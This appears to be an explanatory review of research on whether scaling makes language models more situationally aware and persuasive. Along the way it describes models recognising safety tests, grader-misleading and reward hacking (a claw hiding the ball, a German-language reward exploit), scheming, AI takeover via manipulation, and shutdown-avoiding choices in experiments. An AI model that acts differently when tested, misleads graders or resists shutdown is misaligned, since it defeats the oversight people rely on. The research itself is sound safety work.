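# Does scaling AI capability bring greater situational awareness and persuasion?

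## What scaling, situational awareness and persuasion mean

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and produce text of their own. Capability scaling is the growth of their general ability as developers give them more parameters, data, computing power and training. It is less clear how scaling affects two other groups of abilities. One is situational awareness, or how well a model understands its own situation, such as whether someone is testing it. The other is how well it understands and influences people, which includes persuasion. One view is that these abilities come with general capability, and another is that they depend more on training choices and the setting in which people encounter the model.

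Developers and governments judge a model's safety largely by its behaviour in tests, so if stronger models recognise tests more often, the tests reveal less about how those models behave in ordinary use. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that if persuasiveness grows with model size, it would favour the few actors who control the largest models, whereas if it comes from specialised training, it would be open to many more, including people who mean harm.

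### What "more capable" can mean

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the simplest measure of the model's size. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, usually the more expensive stage, the model learns patterns from a huge amount of text. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Some post-training uses a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how well a reply will score, so that developers can choose or reinforce the better replies.

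Effective compute is the estimated amount of calculation that goes into pre-training, and is usually the horizontal axis of a scaling plot. It is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Hackenburg and colleagues' figures for the open models in their sample equal six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A small model trained on a lot of text can therefore have as much effective compute as a larger one trained on less. Meta's Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-32B has four times the parameters but only 4 trillion tokens, which gives almost the same total, 7.7 × 10²³.

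Benchmarks measure how well a model performs rather than what went into training it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines 41 benchmarks into a single index, on which a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. Release date is a cruder proxy for capability. Newer models usually do better, but the date alone doesn't explain why.

These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. GPT-5 came out after GPT-4.5 and outperformed it on many tasks, including coding, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less computation to train. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training techniques for teaching models to reason step by step, which let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. The estimate is rough because OpenAI does not publish the figures.

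The same problem arises with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, with the same estimated pre-training compute but different post-training. The older version moved opinion by 8.62 percentage points and the newer by 11.76. GPT-4.5, with more than five times the estimated compute, moved it by 10.51. The larger model was therefore more persuasive than the older GPT-4o but less persuasive than the newer one, so a finding about scale means little unless one knows which of these quantities the researchers varied and which they held fixed.

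### Situational awareness

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. The term does not imply consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) takes the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and treats situational awareness as a skill that comes in degrees and that behavioural tests can measure.

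Most later work, including *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), divides situational awareness into three parts. The first is a model's knowledge of itself, such as that it is a language model, who developed it, and what it can and cannot do. The second is knowledge of its present circumstances, such as whether the current conversation is part of training, a test or real use. The third is the ability to act on both kinds of knowledge. For example, a prompt might tell a model to reply in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that replies in German has applied a fact about itself to its next action without being told which case it falls under. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a collection of more than 13,000 questions, covers all three parts.

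*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. The paper explains the last condition with an analogy from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes with total amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine, but he will not look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a language model could accurately describe how laboratories run safety tests without ever applying that knowledge to the prompt it is given.

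Papers define "situational awareness" differently. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes causal inference and planning puzzles with coloured blocks under the term, but counts self-knowledge separately. Its situational awareness score is therefore broader than some others because it includes these tasks, and narrower because it leaves out self-knowledge.

Evaluation awareness, a part of situational awareness, is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. It is verbalized when it appears in the model's output ("this looks like a test") and unverbalized when it appears only in the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal difference between test prompts and real ones in all six models they studied, but at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test questions contained no verbal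 sign of it.

This is already a practical difficulty for safety testing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main developments of the preceding year, and Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model remarked too often that it was being tested. Disguising tests better may solve only part of the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates clues in the test environment, which designers can try to remove, from clues in the task itself. If a test involves a high-stakes job that nobody yet gives to a model, the task alone is reasonable grounds for suspicion.

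### Understanding people and influencing them

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. Tests of it often nest one belief inside another. *AwarenessBench*, for example, includes a question about where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is. Theory of mind may help with persuasion, but the two need separate tests because a model might answer such questions correctly and still write an unpersuasive argument.

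Persuasion is the use of communication to change what people believe or do. Bengio and colleagues' definition includes rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority, but excludes force. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion and distinguish it from rational persuasion by its method. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons and leaves them room to weigh these, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their capacity to reason. Deception, the deliberate creation of false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation.

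Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed minds "persuasive efficacy" because we cannot tell from a shift in opinion alone whether good arguments, manipulative tricks or both produced it.

They also separate a model's ability to do something from its propensity, which is how often it does it. In one condition they instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it a hidden goal without that instruction. They then counted how often the techniques appeared and, separately, measured how far participants changed their beliefs and behaviour. Using the techniques more often did not consistently lead to greater change. A model may therefore be able to manipulate people but rarely do it, or try often with little effect. Evaluation awareness needs the same distinction, since asking a model outright whether a conversation is a test measures its ability,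 while counting its unprompted remarks about being tested measures something closer to propensity. Much of the evidence on both comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with a model on its abilities and safety tests.

### Measuring whether a model can tell a test from real use

Studies of test recognition usually report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a detector scores five prompts from tests and five from real users, and a higher score means "more like a test". The test prompts score 10, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and the real ones score 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1. Matching every test prompt with every real one gives 25 pairs, and the table shows how many the detector puts in the right order.

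| Test prompt's score | Real prompts that score lower | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 6, 4, 2, 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 6, 4, 2, 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2 |

The total is 18 out of 25, an AUROC of 0.72. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect detector gives 1. A value well below 0.5 is still informative because the scores can be reversed. Reversing this detector's scores would give 0.28, and reversing them again would restore the 0.72.

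The share of prompts a detector labels correctly depends on the cut-off, so an AUROC of 0.72 does not mean that it labels 72% of them correctly. If every prompt scoring above 5.5 counts as a test, the detector gets six of the ten right; with the cut-off at 4.5, it gets seven. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing models.

The detector may be the model itself, answering a direct question, or a linear probe. As a model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, its internal activity. A linear probe is a direction in the space of those lists that researchers use to tell whether the model represents some distinction there. In the simplest version, they average the activity over test prompts and over real prompts, then take the direction from one average to the other. A new prompt's score is how far its activity lies along that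 direction.

Probing requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can do it only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. It is also not always clear what the information is. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that standard test questions share a recognisable layout and style, so a probe may respond to those rather than to the fact that the model is being tested.

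### Measuring persuasion

Researchers need human subjects and a comparison group to measure persuasion. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, British adults first rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to talk with one of several models, each instructed to argue for a set position, or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted two to ten turns, and participants then rated the same statements again.

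The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between the people who talked to the persuader and the control group, in percentage points (pp). If the first group ends at 61 and the second at 52, the effect is 9 pp. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average beforehand, so the difference comes from the conversation rather than from who chose to talk to a chatbot. The average doesn't show how the change is spread, so an effect of 9 pp could mean that everyone moved a little or that one person in ten moved 90 points.

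Percentage points (pp) are also easy to confuse with per cent. One instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 pp, an increase of about 2.3 pp, or 27%.

The size of a measured persuasion effect depends on the control group as well as the model. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, control participants read information cards that already favoured one option, so the measured effects are what a conversation adds to slanted reading material. The same model should show a larger effect against a control group that faced no persuasion, so the two kinds of figure do not belong in one ranking.

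### Three shapes of growth

Scaling plots usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, typically ten. The invented figures below show three ways an effect of 4 points might grow.

| Compute | Straight line on a logarithmic axis | Power law | Flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 16 | 8.5 |
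| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 9.25 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 64 | 9.6 |

In the second column, each tenfold increase adds 2 points. Under the power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the effect, here by 2, so the plot is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic. The flattening curve closes half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 10 at each step and never passes it.

The 2025 persuasion experiments fit the first pattern, with a gain of 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in effective compute. On an ordinary axis, such a line rises steeply and then seems to level off, because the first 2 points in the table take 9 units of compute and the next 2 take 90. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, plotted one result on both kinds of axis, using parameters instead of compute, and described it as sharply diminishing returns. That description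 is fair, but a logarithmic line keeps rising for as long as someone can pay for the next tenfold increase, so an argument that persuasion will stop improving needs further evidence.

It is hard to tell from data which of the three curves applies. Up to a thousandfold increase, the logarithmic and flattening columns never differ by more than one point, which is within the error of many experiments. They differ clearly only in the last row. Having few data points makes this harder, because any of the three curves can pass through two points. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) objects to an earlier claim that evaluation awareness follows a power law, partly because that claim typically rested on only one or two sizes from each model family.

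## The case that these abilities come with general capability

People who expect situational awareness and persuasion to grow with general capability have relied mainly on an argument about training, because a trend across one or two model sizes proves little. They think these abilities would be by-products of making models more capable, even if developers didn't aim for them. In their view, training a model to predict text, and then to do useful work, already favours models that can understand people, identify what they are and influence whoever judges their output.

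### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which treats social manipulation as a strategic ability. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists it among six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world, since manipulation could help the AI escape human control and win support. To have a superpower in Bostrom's sense, an AI must substantially exceed the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. Not every advanced AI would start out persuasive, because AI systems may have very uneven skills, but one that excelled at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. A blog's notes on the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), quote Bostrom as saying that other intellectual abilities are within such a system's "indirect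 reach".

In a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Davis pointed out that brains grew far more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's advantage over us to a man's advantage over a mouse, and Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant's advantage over a mouse. By the same reasoning, a model could understand people far better than its predecessors and still gain little influence over them.

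Later versions of the argument do not depend on an AI that improves itself. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), imagines a company that trains one model, Alex, to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers, and finally to earn rewards, many of them given by people, on a wide range of difficult tasks. Cotra argues that if this makes Alex capable of advanced science, Alex will also understand its own training very well, and will find it as obvious that it is a machine learning model as that dropped objects fall. Cotra deliberately simplified the scenario and assumed that the company races ahead with only basic safety measures.

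*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* makes a similar case about models that learn from human ratings. Carlsmith (2023) is more cautious. *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems will pretend to share their developers' goals during training in order to gain power later, which would require situational awareness. Carlsmith finds "relatively strong arguments" for expecting that awareness by default, but only in certain kinds of system, mainly those that do real-world tasks with live access to information about themselves.

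The later three writers claim that the training that makes a model broadly useful also tends to produce situational awareness and some skill at influencing its graders, unless developers work to prevent it. None of the writers makes the stricter claim that all these abilities rise smoothly with model size.

### How training could produce the abilities

Cotra points out that, during pre-training, a model could learn to predict one narrow kind of text, such as wedding announcements in the *New York Times*, by memorising examples. It could predict many kinds moderately well from crude statistics about language. But to predict many kinds accurately, it needs more general principles, including what Cotra calls "intuitive psychology". Keeping track of what each character knows and wants, for instance, helps a model continue a quarrel in a novel. If more computing power improves prediction, it should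 therefore improve the model's understanding of people too.

The same text includes papers, code and tweets that explain how developers train and test language models, as Berglund and colleagues note. A model that predicts such documents well must know a good deal about language models, but it may not need to know that it is one. Carlsmith doubts that predicting the next word gives a model much reason to form a concept of itself. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it could form one anyway, because once its internal picture of the world includes AI companies and their products, identifying itself as one of those products would make the picture more accurate.

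Reinforcement learning gives models a stronger incentive, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes several cases in which self-knowledge raises reward. A model that can tell what it knows from what it doesn't will express confidence that better matches its accuracy. If it understands its own abilities, it can choose plans it can carry out. It will also follow requests better if it knows what people usually want from AI systems and how they tend to fail. Cotra adds that graders have reason to teach a model about its situation directly, because that makes it a better assistant.

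Long tasks in the real world strengthen this incentive. Carlsmith's extreme example is a robot butler, which must know where its body is so it doesn't knock over the plants, what time it is so it can schedule appointments, and what its abilities are so it can judge which jobs to accept. Much of this also applies to software that answers a user's email and works on the user's computer. Such an assistant needs to know whom it is working for and what its actions will change, and with internet access it can read about the company that made it. Carlsmith concedes that the argument is harder to make for coding, which less clearly requires a model to know anything about itself.

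Training on human ratings can teach a model to influence people, because graders reward what looks good to them, which isn't always what is good. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes an experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a claw. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably earn more reward by lying about it than by being honest. More thoughtful graders would catch more of this behavior, but the model would then have an incentive to find ways to mislead them too.

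Not all of these incentives lead to persuasion. A model can earn a high rating by telling graders what they already believe, without changing anyone's mind, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites studies in which this behavior emerged as models trained on human ratings grew larger. Convincing a grader that poor work is good is closer to what persuasion experiments measure, but it still differs from changing a stranger's view on a political issue. The by-product argument is therefore weaker for persuasion than for situational awareness.

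### Acting on facts met only in training

Text about AI in the training data can affect how a model acts only if the model can use what it learned in training when the prompt doesn't mention it. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model can follow the instruction "answer in German" directly if it is in the prompt, but if it appeared only in a training document, the model has to recall it, recognise that it applies and act on it. A model that does this well could recognise a safety test from a published paper it learned about in training, and work out how to pass.

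Berglund and colleagues tested a simple form of this in 2023. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which replies in German. The training text contained no examples of these chatbots' replies. They then asked the models to answer a question as Pangolin, without mentioning German or letting them reason in writing first, and counted a reply in German as a success.

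After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6%. It scored 2% with no fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, it scored 17%. Accuracy then rose with model size in both families they tested, GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1. Part of that rise had little to do with out-of-context reasoning, since the smaller models were also worse at the tasks when the prompt contained the instructions. Even the smallest models could learn to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but they were worse at acting on them.

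In a harder version, the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so the model had to combine two facts from separate documents. The best score was 9%.

Another experiment added reinforcement learning. The researchers asked for a film review and rewarded each reply by the formula

reward = sentiment + 10 × German,

where sentiment runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and German is 1 if the reply is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt mentioned Pangolin but not German. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters that had read about Pangolin soon replied in German 88% of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16, of which about 8.8 came from the German. A control model, trained on the same text without the descriptions of Pangolin, never discovered the trick and levelled off at about 0.95. Reading about a flaw in the reward had made it possible for reinforcement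 learning to exploit it. The set-up was artificial, with an enormous bonus and a prompt that named the right chatbot, but it combined two parts of the by-product argument in one small model.

These models are now old, and later studies have found more elaborate kinds of out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reviews several. In a 2024 study by Treutlein and colleagues, models inferred a hidden concept from training examples that each gave only part of the information. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned to always choose the risky option could, in some circumstances, describe themselves as risky.

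A model may also learn about itself without reading about AI. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data, and adjusted their predictions when the researchers changed the models' behaviour. Because the models were trained to predict themselves, the result does not show that this ability arises as a by-product of general capability.

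Berglund and colleagues had only fine-tuned existing models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pre-trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the training text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions, one of which served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose that action.

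| Text about AI in pre-training | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount, plus documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Those about good behaviour also affected scenarios they didn't cover, which is hard to explain by memorisation. Some of the difference survived post-training. When instructed to behave well, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without the added documents. However, after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the one without added documents, so models do not simply imitate the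 behaviour described in their training text.

The study gives the by-product argument good evidence that text about AI shapes what a model does when it takes the role of an AI. It did not test the effect of scale, since all four models were the same size. Supporters of the rival view can also point out that the developers' choice of text made a difference of 36 percentage points with no change in size.

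### Why a useful ability might not develop

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that training will produce an ability because it would help with the task. In Berglund and colleagues' failed first attempt, the training text repeated the facts about the chatbots 300 times. Using those facts would have given the right answer, but the model could not do so until the researchers varied the wording. They also found that a model trained on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not supply the name when given the start of a sentence about who the mayor was.

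Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean how much room training leaves a model to fall short of the highest possible reward. Training with little slack is like a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind on profits, while training with a lot of slack is like a firm where people drink martinis at lunch and only have to make some money sometimes. The more slack there is, the less we can conclude that a model has an ability just because that ability would have raised its reward.

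Carlsmith's tentative impression in 2023 was that pre-training has less slack than reinforcement learning, meaning that it puts more pressure on a model to perform well. If so, the by-product argument would be weaker, because knowing what it is helps a model little in pre-training and much more in reinforcement learning, where the pressure is lower. Epoch AI's analysis of GPT-5 suggests that developers now get much more of a model's ability from post-training, which would make this objection less important. Carlsmith also thinks that longer training on more data might reduce slack.

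Another doubt is whether a model that describes itself correctly has self-knowledge. GPT-4 could state that it was a language model trained by OpenAI, but it might have learned this only as the expected answer to a question. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 did many sophisticated tasks whether or not it had situational awareness, so if it lacked this awareness, more capable successors might lack it too.

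Cotra argues that a model able to do advanced science would not need specific training to become situationally aware, because its training would contain so many clues to its situation that it could work it out. Removing enough of those clues to prevent this would destroy much of the model's economic value. Carlsmith responds to the worry that a model's answers about itself are only memorised by looking at how the model uses them. If "I am GPT-4" fits coherently into everything else the model does, he argues, the default assumption should be that it understands the statement. He adds that past claims that language models cannot really reason "have aged quite poorly".

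Cotra thinks it is dangerous to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a world-changing model but too weak to find strategies that mislead graders and reliably earn more reward.

I find no single answer in these replies that covers every ability.

Cotra's point about clues works well for situational awareness, because a model can infer facts about itself from evidence. It works less well for persuasion, which also depends on how listeners react. Cotra's point about reward applies only where misleading people reliably increases the model's reward. The replies also don't settle when these abilities would develop. Cotra describes a model that can already do advanced science, and Carlsmith acknowledges having no detailed account of when situational awareness should appear.

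### What the view predicts

If the by-product view is right, larger models from the same family, trained in the same way, should know more about themselves, recognise tests more often, understand people better and be more persuasive. Across families and developers, these abilities should rise with general benchmark scores. They should also appear even when developers haven't trained for them, and models should use them without being prompted to.

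This view would be weaker if self-knowledge stayed flat while general ability kept rising, if equally capable models differed widely because of a choice in post-training, or if a small model matched a much larger one after a little specialised training. The newer GPT-4o's lead over the larger GPT-4.5 in persuasion may be evidence of this kind, but it is only one comparison.

Evidence that an ability appears only after training aimed at it would count against Cotra's argument, but evidence that post-training improves the ability would not, because the argument already includes reinforcement learning on human ratings. For the same reason, a newer model's higher score is weak support for the view if its developer may have trained it for that ability.

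Researchers could adapt Tice and colleagues' method for a more direct test. They would remove most text about AI from the training data of models of several sizes, then measure how much each model knows about its own situation. If Cotra is right that capable models can work this out from indirect clues, filtering should reduce this knowledge less in larger models. If the reduction is the same at every size, the knowledge depends mainly on the text that developers choose to include.

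## The case that training and setting matter more than scale

The opposing view is that persuasion and situational awareness depend mostly on what developers train a model to do, what they tell it, and the circumstances in which people use it. People who hold this view can accept that general ability also helps, but less than these factors do.

### Limits on influence

A persuader has to win someone's attention, and then compete with what that person already believes and with everything else they hear. If these obstacles are the main limit on persuasion, a cleverer persuader will gain little. Election campaigns offer good evidence because they pay professionals to change minds.

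In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and added nine of their own. In both sets, the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. From the earlier experiments, they estimated that contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800 (0.13 percentage points), and they thought the evidence could support at most one in 175 (0.57 points).

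Inattention cannot fully explain this, because in the nine new studies canvassers spoke to voters at their doors. Rival campaigns did not simply cancel out the effect either, because the researchers assigned voters to groups at random, and a rival could not have countered the message in only one group without knowing who was in it.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, by election day, voters have already heard the arguments and kept the information they care about, and party labels tell most of them how to vote. Campaigns should therefore persuade more voters where there are no party labels, or before the other side has made its case. The experiments showed clear effects in primaries, where candidates of the same party compete, and in votes on ballot measures. Contact long before a general election also changed people's stated choices at first, by about 3 percentage points on average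 excluding one unusual study, but the effect faded in both experiments that measured it again later. The organisation that did the canvassing for the new studies had larger effects than usual in a 2015 primary and a 2015 special election, but almost none close to the 2016 general election. It used a similar approach throughout, so the difference came from the setting.

These results are compatible with the effects of 8 to 12 percentage points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured for chatbots. Their participants discussed political issues rather than choosing between party candidates, and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. They were also paid to take part, whereas a persuader elsewhere has to get people's attention. The two sets of figures measure different things, since average agreement can shift without changing any votes.

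Kalla and Broockman compared settings but did not compare ordinary persuaders with exceptionally good ones. They acknowledge that campaigns might develop more effective messages. They also found that campaigns could change votes when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the opposing side spent heavily to identify persuadable voters. If AI made that search cheaper, such cases might become more common.

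The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than we tend to assume, because they weigh a new claim against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. With Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, Mercier has also argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* reports evidence on the other side, but also quotes a blogger, Stafford, who credits people with "a significant degree of native scepticism" and doubts that persuasive text on every surface would pull them in every direction. This argument is strongest for messages from strangers and less reassuring about an assistant that someone has used every day for a year and found reliable.

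In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people are already close to the best possible performance in some tasks. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critical response, argues that evidence is already falsifying this prediction. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But changing one's mind in a debate usually has no consequences, so the study is weak evidence about persuading people to act against their own interests. The response also cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Those cases are closer to what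 Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, though they cannot show how often such influence succeeds or whether a person would have been less influential.

If listeners' attention and prior beliefs limit persuasion, they should limit the gains from special training as well as those from scale. The argument from limits is therefore a reason to expect small gains from scale, but not to expect larger gains from training, as the rest of the view does.

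### Learning from a changed mind

Another argument is that reinforcement learning, which depends on scoring a model's attempts, is harder to apply to persuasion than to mathematics. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost at once, but to find out whether an argument changed someone's mind, researchers have to find a person, hold the conversation and ask.

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) proposes that AI is easier to train on tasks whose results are easier to check, and lists five properties that matter. Wei does not discuss persuasion, but his list shows where persuasion differs from mathematics.

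| Property | Mathematics with a known answer | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what success is | Yes | Partly: a changed rating is clear, but it may not last |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No |
| Many attempts can run at once | Yes | Only with many participants |
| The result reflects the quality of the attempt | Yes | Weakly, for any one person |
| Attempts can be ranked from better to worse | Yes, by averaging over many problems | Yes, by averaging over many people |

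Noise is expensive because people's ratings move for reasons unrelated to the argument. Suppose the changes in their ratings have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 20 points, and one version of an argument is truly 2 points better than another. By the usual formula, an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 2² ≈ 1,570

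people for each version. A difference half as large would need four times as many.

Developers don't have to test every argument on new people. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to train a reward model that predicted how far each turn of a conversation would change the participant's opinion. A persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. At the study's average of nine minutes a conversation, collecting the data would have taken about 8,400 hours of participants' time. But the trained reward model can score new replies without another experiment, and choosing replies this way brought a model of 8 billion parameters roughly level with GPT-4o.

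Models may be able to practice persuasion more cheaply on existing data. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) turned records of people persuading each other into training environments for reinforcement learning, and even small models improved. Companies with popular chatbots also have vast numbers of conversations, and in some of them users say that an argument convinced them. Those statements are a biased measure of persuasion, since many people change their minds without saying so and others agree out of politeness.

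A commenter on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* expects AI to master tasks that are expensive to check much sooner than tasks that are hard to check for other reasons. Measuring an immediate change of opinion belongs mainly in the expensive group. Lasting influence is harder to train for. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A reward model trained on immediate reactions may therefore favour arguments that work briefly over ones with lasting effects.

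The feedback argument therefore explains why persuasion may improve more slowly than mathematics, but it does not show that persuasion will stay poor. The reply also supports the wider case for training, because a developer who pays for the right data can make a model more persuasive without making it larger.

### What developers tell a model about itself

A model has to be told some of what it knows about its situation. Training ends before the public uses a model, so the model cannot learn today's date from it. Developers often supply the date, the model's name and the tools it can use in the system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation. They can also teach the model its name and purpose through examples in post-training. On this view, a model's self-knowledge comes largely from its developers, who could give the same facts to a small model or withhold them from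 a large one.

Training and setting better explain which facts a model knows than how well it can use them. That ability improved with model size in Berglund and colleagues' experiments. A large model might also infer facts that its developers withheld, as Cotra expects. We learn little about either ability when a model reports the date given in its system prompt.

Developers rarely want a model to treat a conversation as a test, but they may accidentally train it to do so. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* (2026) follows an open model with 32 billion parameters whose developers released saved copies from successive stages of training. The researchers gave each copy the same 444 safety prompts, eight times each, and used another model to check whether its written reasoning mentioned a possible test. At the end of pre-training, about 1.2% of the coherent chains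 of reasoning mentioned one. The rate was much higher during fine-tuning on examples, fell sharply after training on preferred and rejected replies, and rose again, by about half on average, during reinforcement learning.

The Olmo model could have learned to mention tests by imitating its fine-tuning examples, which would explain the first rise. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, wrote the replies in those examples, and 21% of its replies to the 6,735 safety prompts that the researchers examined mentioned a possible test. Imitation doesn't explain how DeepSeek-R1 itself acquired the habit. Size may also matter. On the same prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters mentioned a test in 8% of its replies, compared with 1.6% for the version with 0.6 billion, though the two may have had different post-training.

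Heidari and colleagues also followed a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model through training, using questions designed to test honesty. The share of replies with at least weak signs of test awareness rose from 0.9% before post-training to 3.4% after fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final version. Preference training barely changed the share, so the sharp fall in the other study may depend on the prompts. Linear probes could already distinguish tests from real use before any post-training, and did so better after fine-tuning. Pre-training had evidently taught the model some of the distinction, and post-training made it clearer and the model more likely to express it in words.

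Reinforcement learning gives models practice in settings that resemble tests, since each task has a grader. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of the training of o3, a reasoning model. During reinforcement learning to improve its capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The model's size did not change, so training must have caused the rise. But this was training for general ability, and the by-product view predicts that such training would have this effect. OpenAI has also seen more reasoning about grading and oversight in later training runs, which makes it less likely that one unusual choice of tasks caused the rise.

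In other cases, the cause may be training in good behaviour. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers found internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, and weakened them. Many of these features were associated with fake or suspicious situations. When the researchers weakened one of those, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

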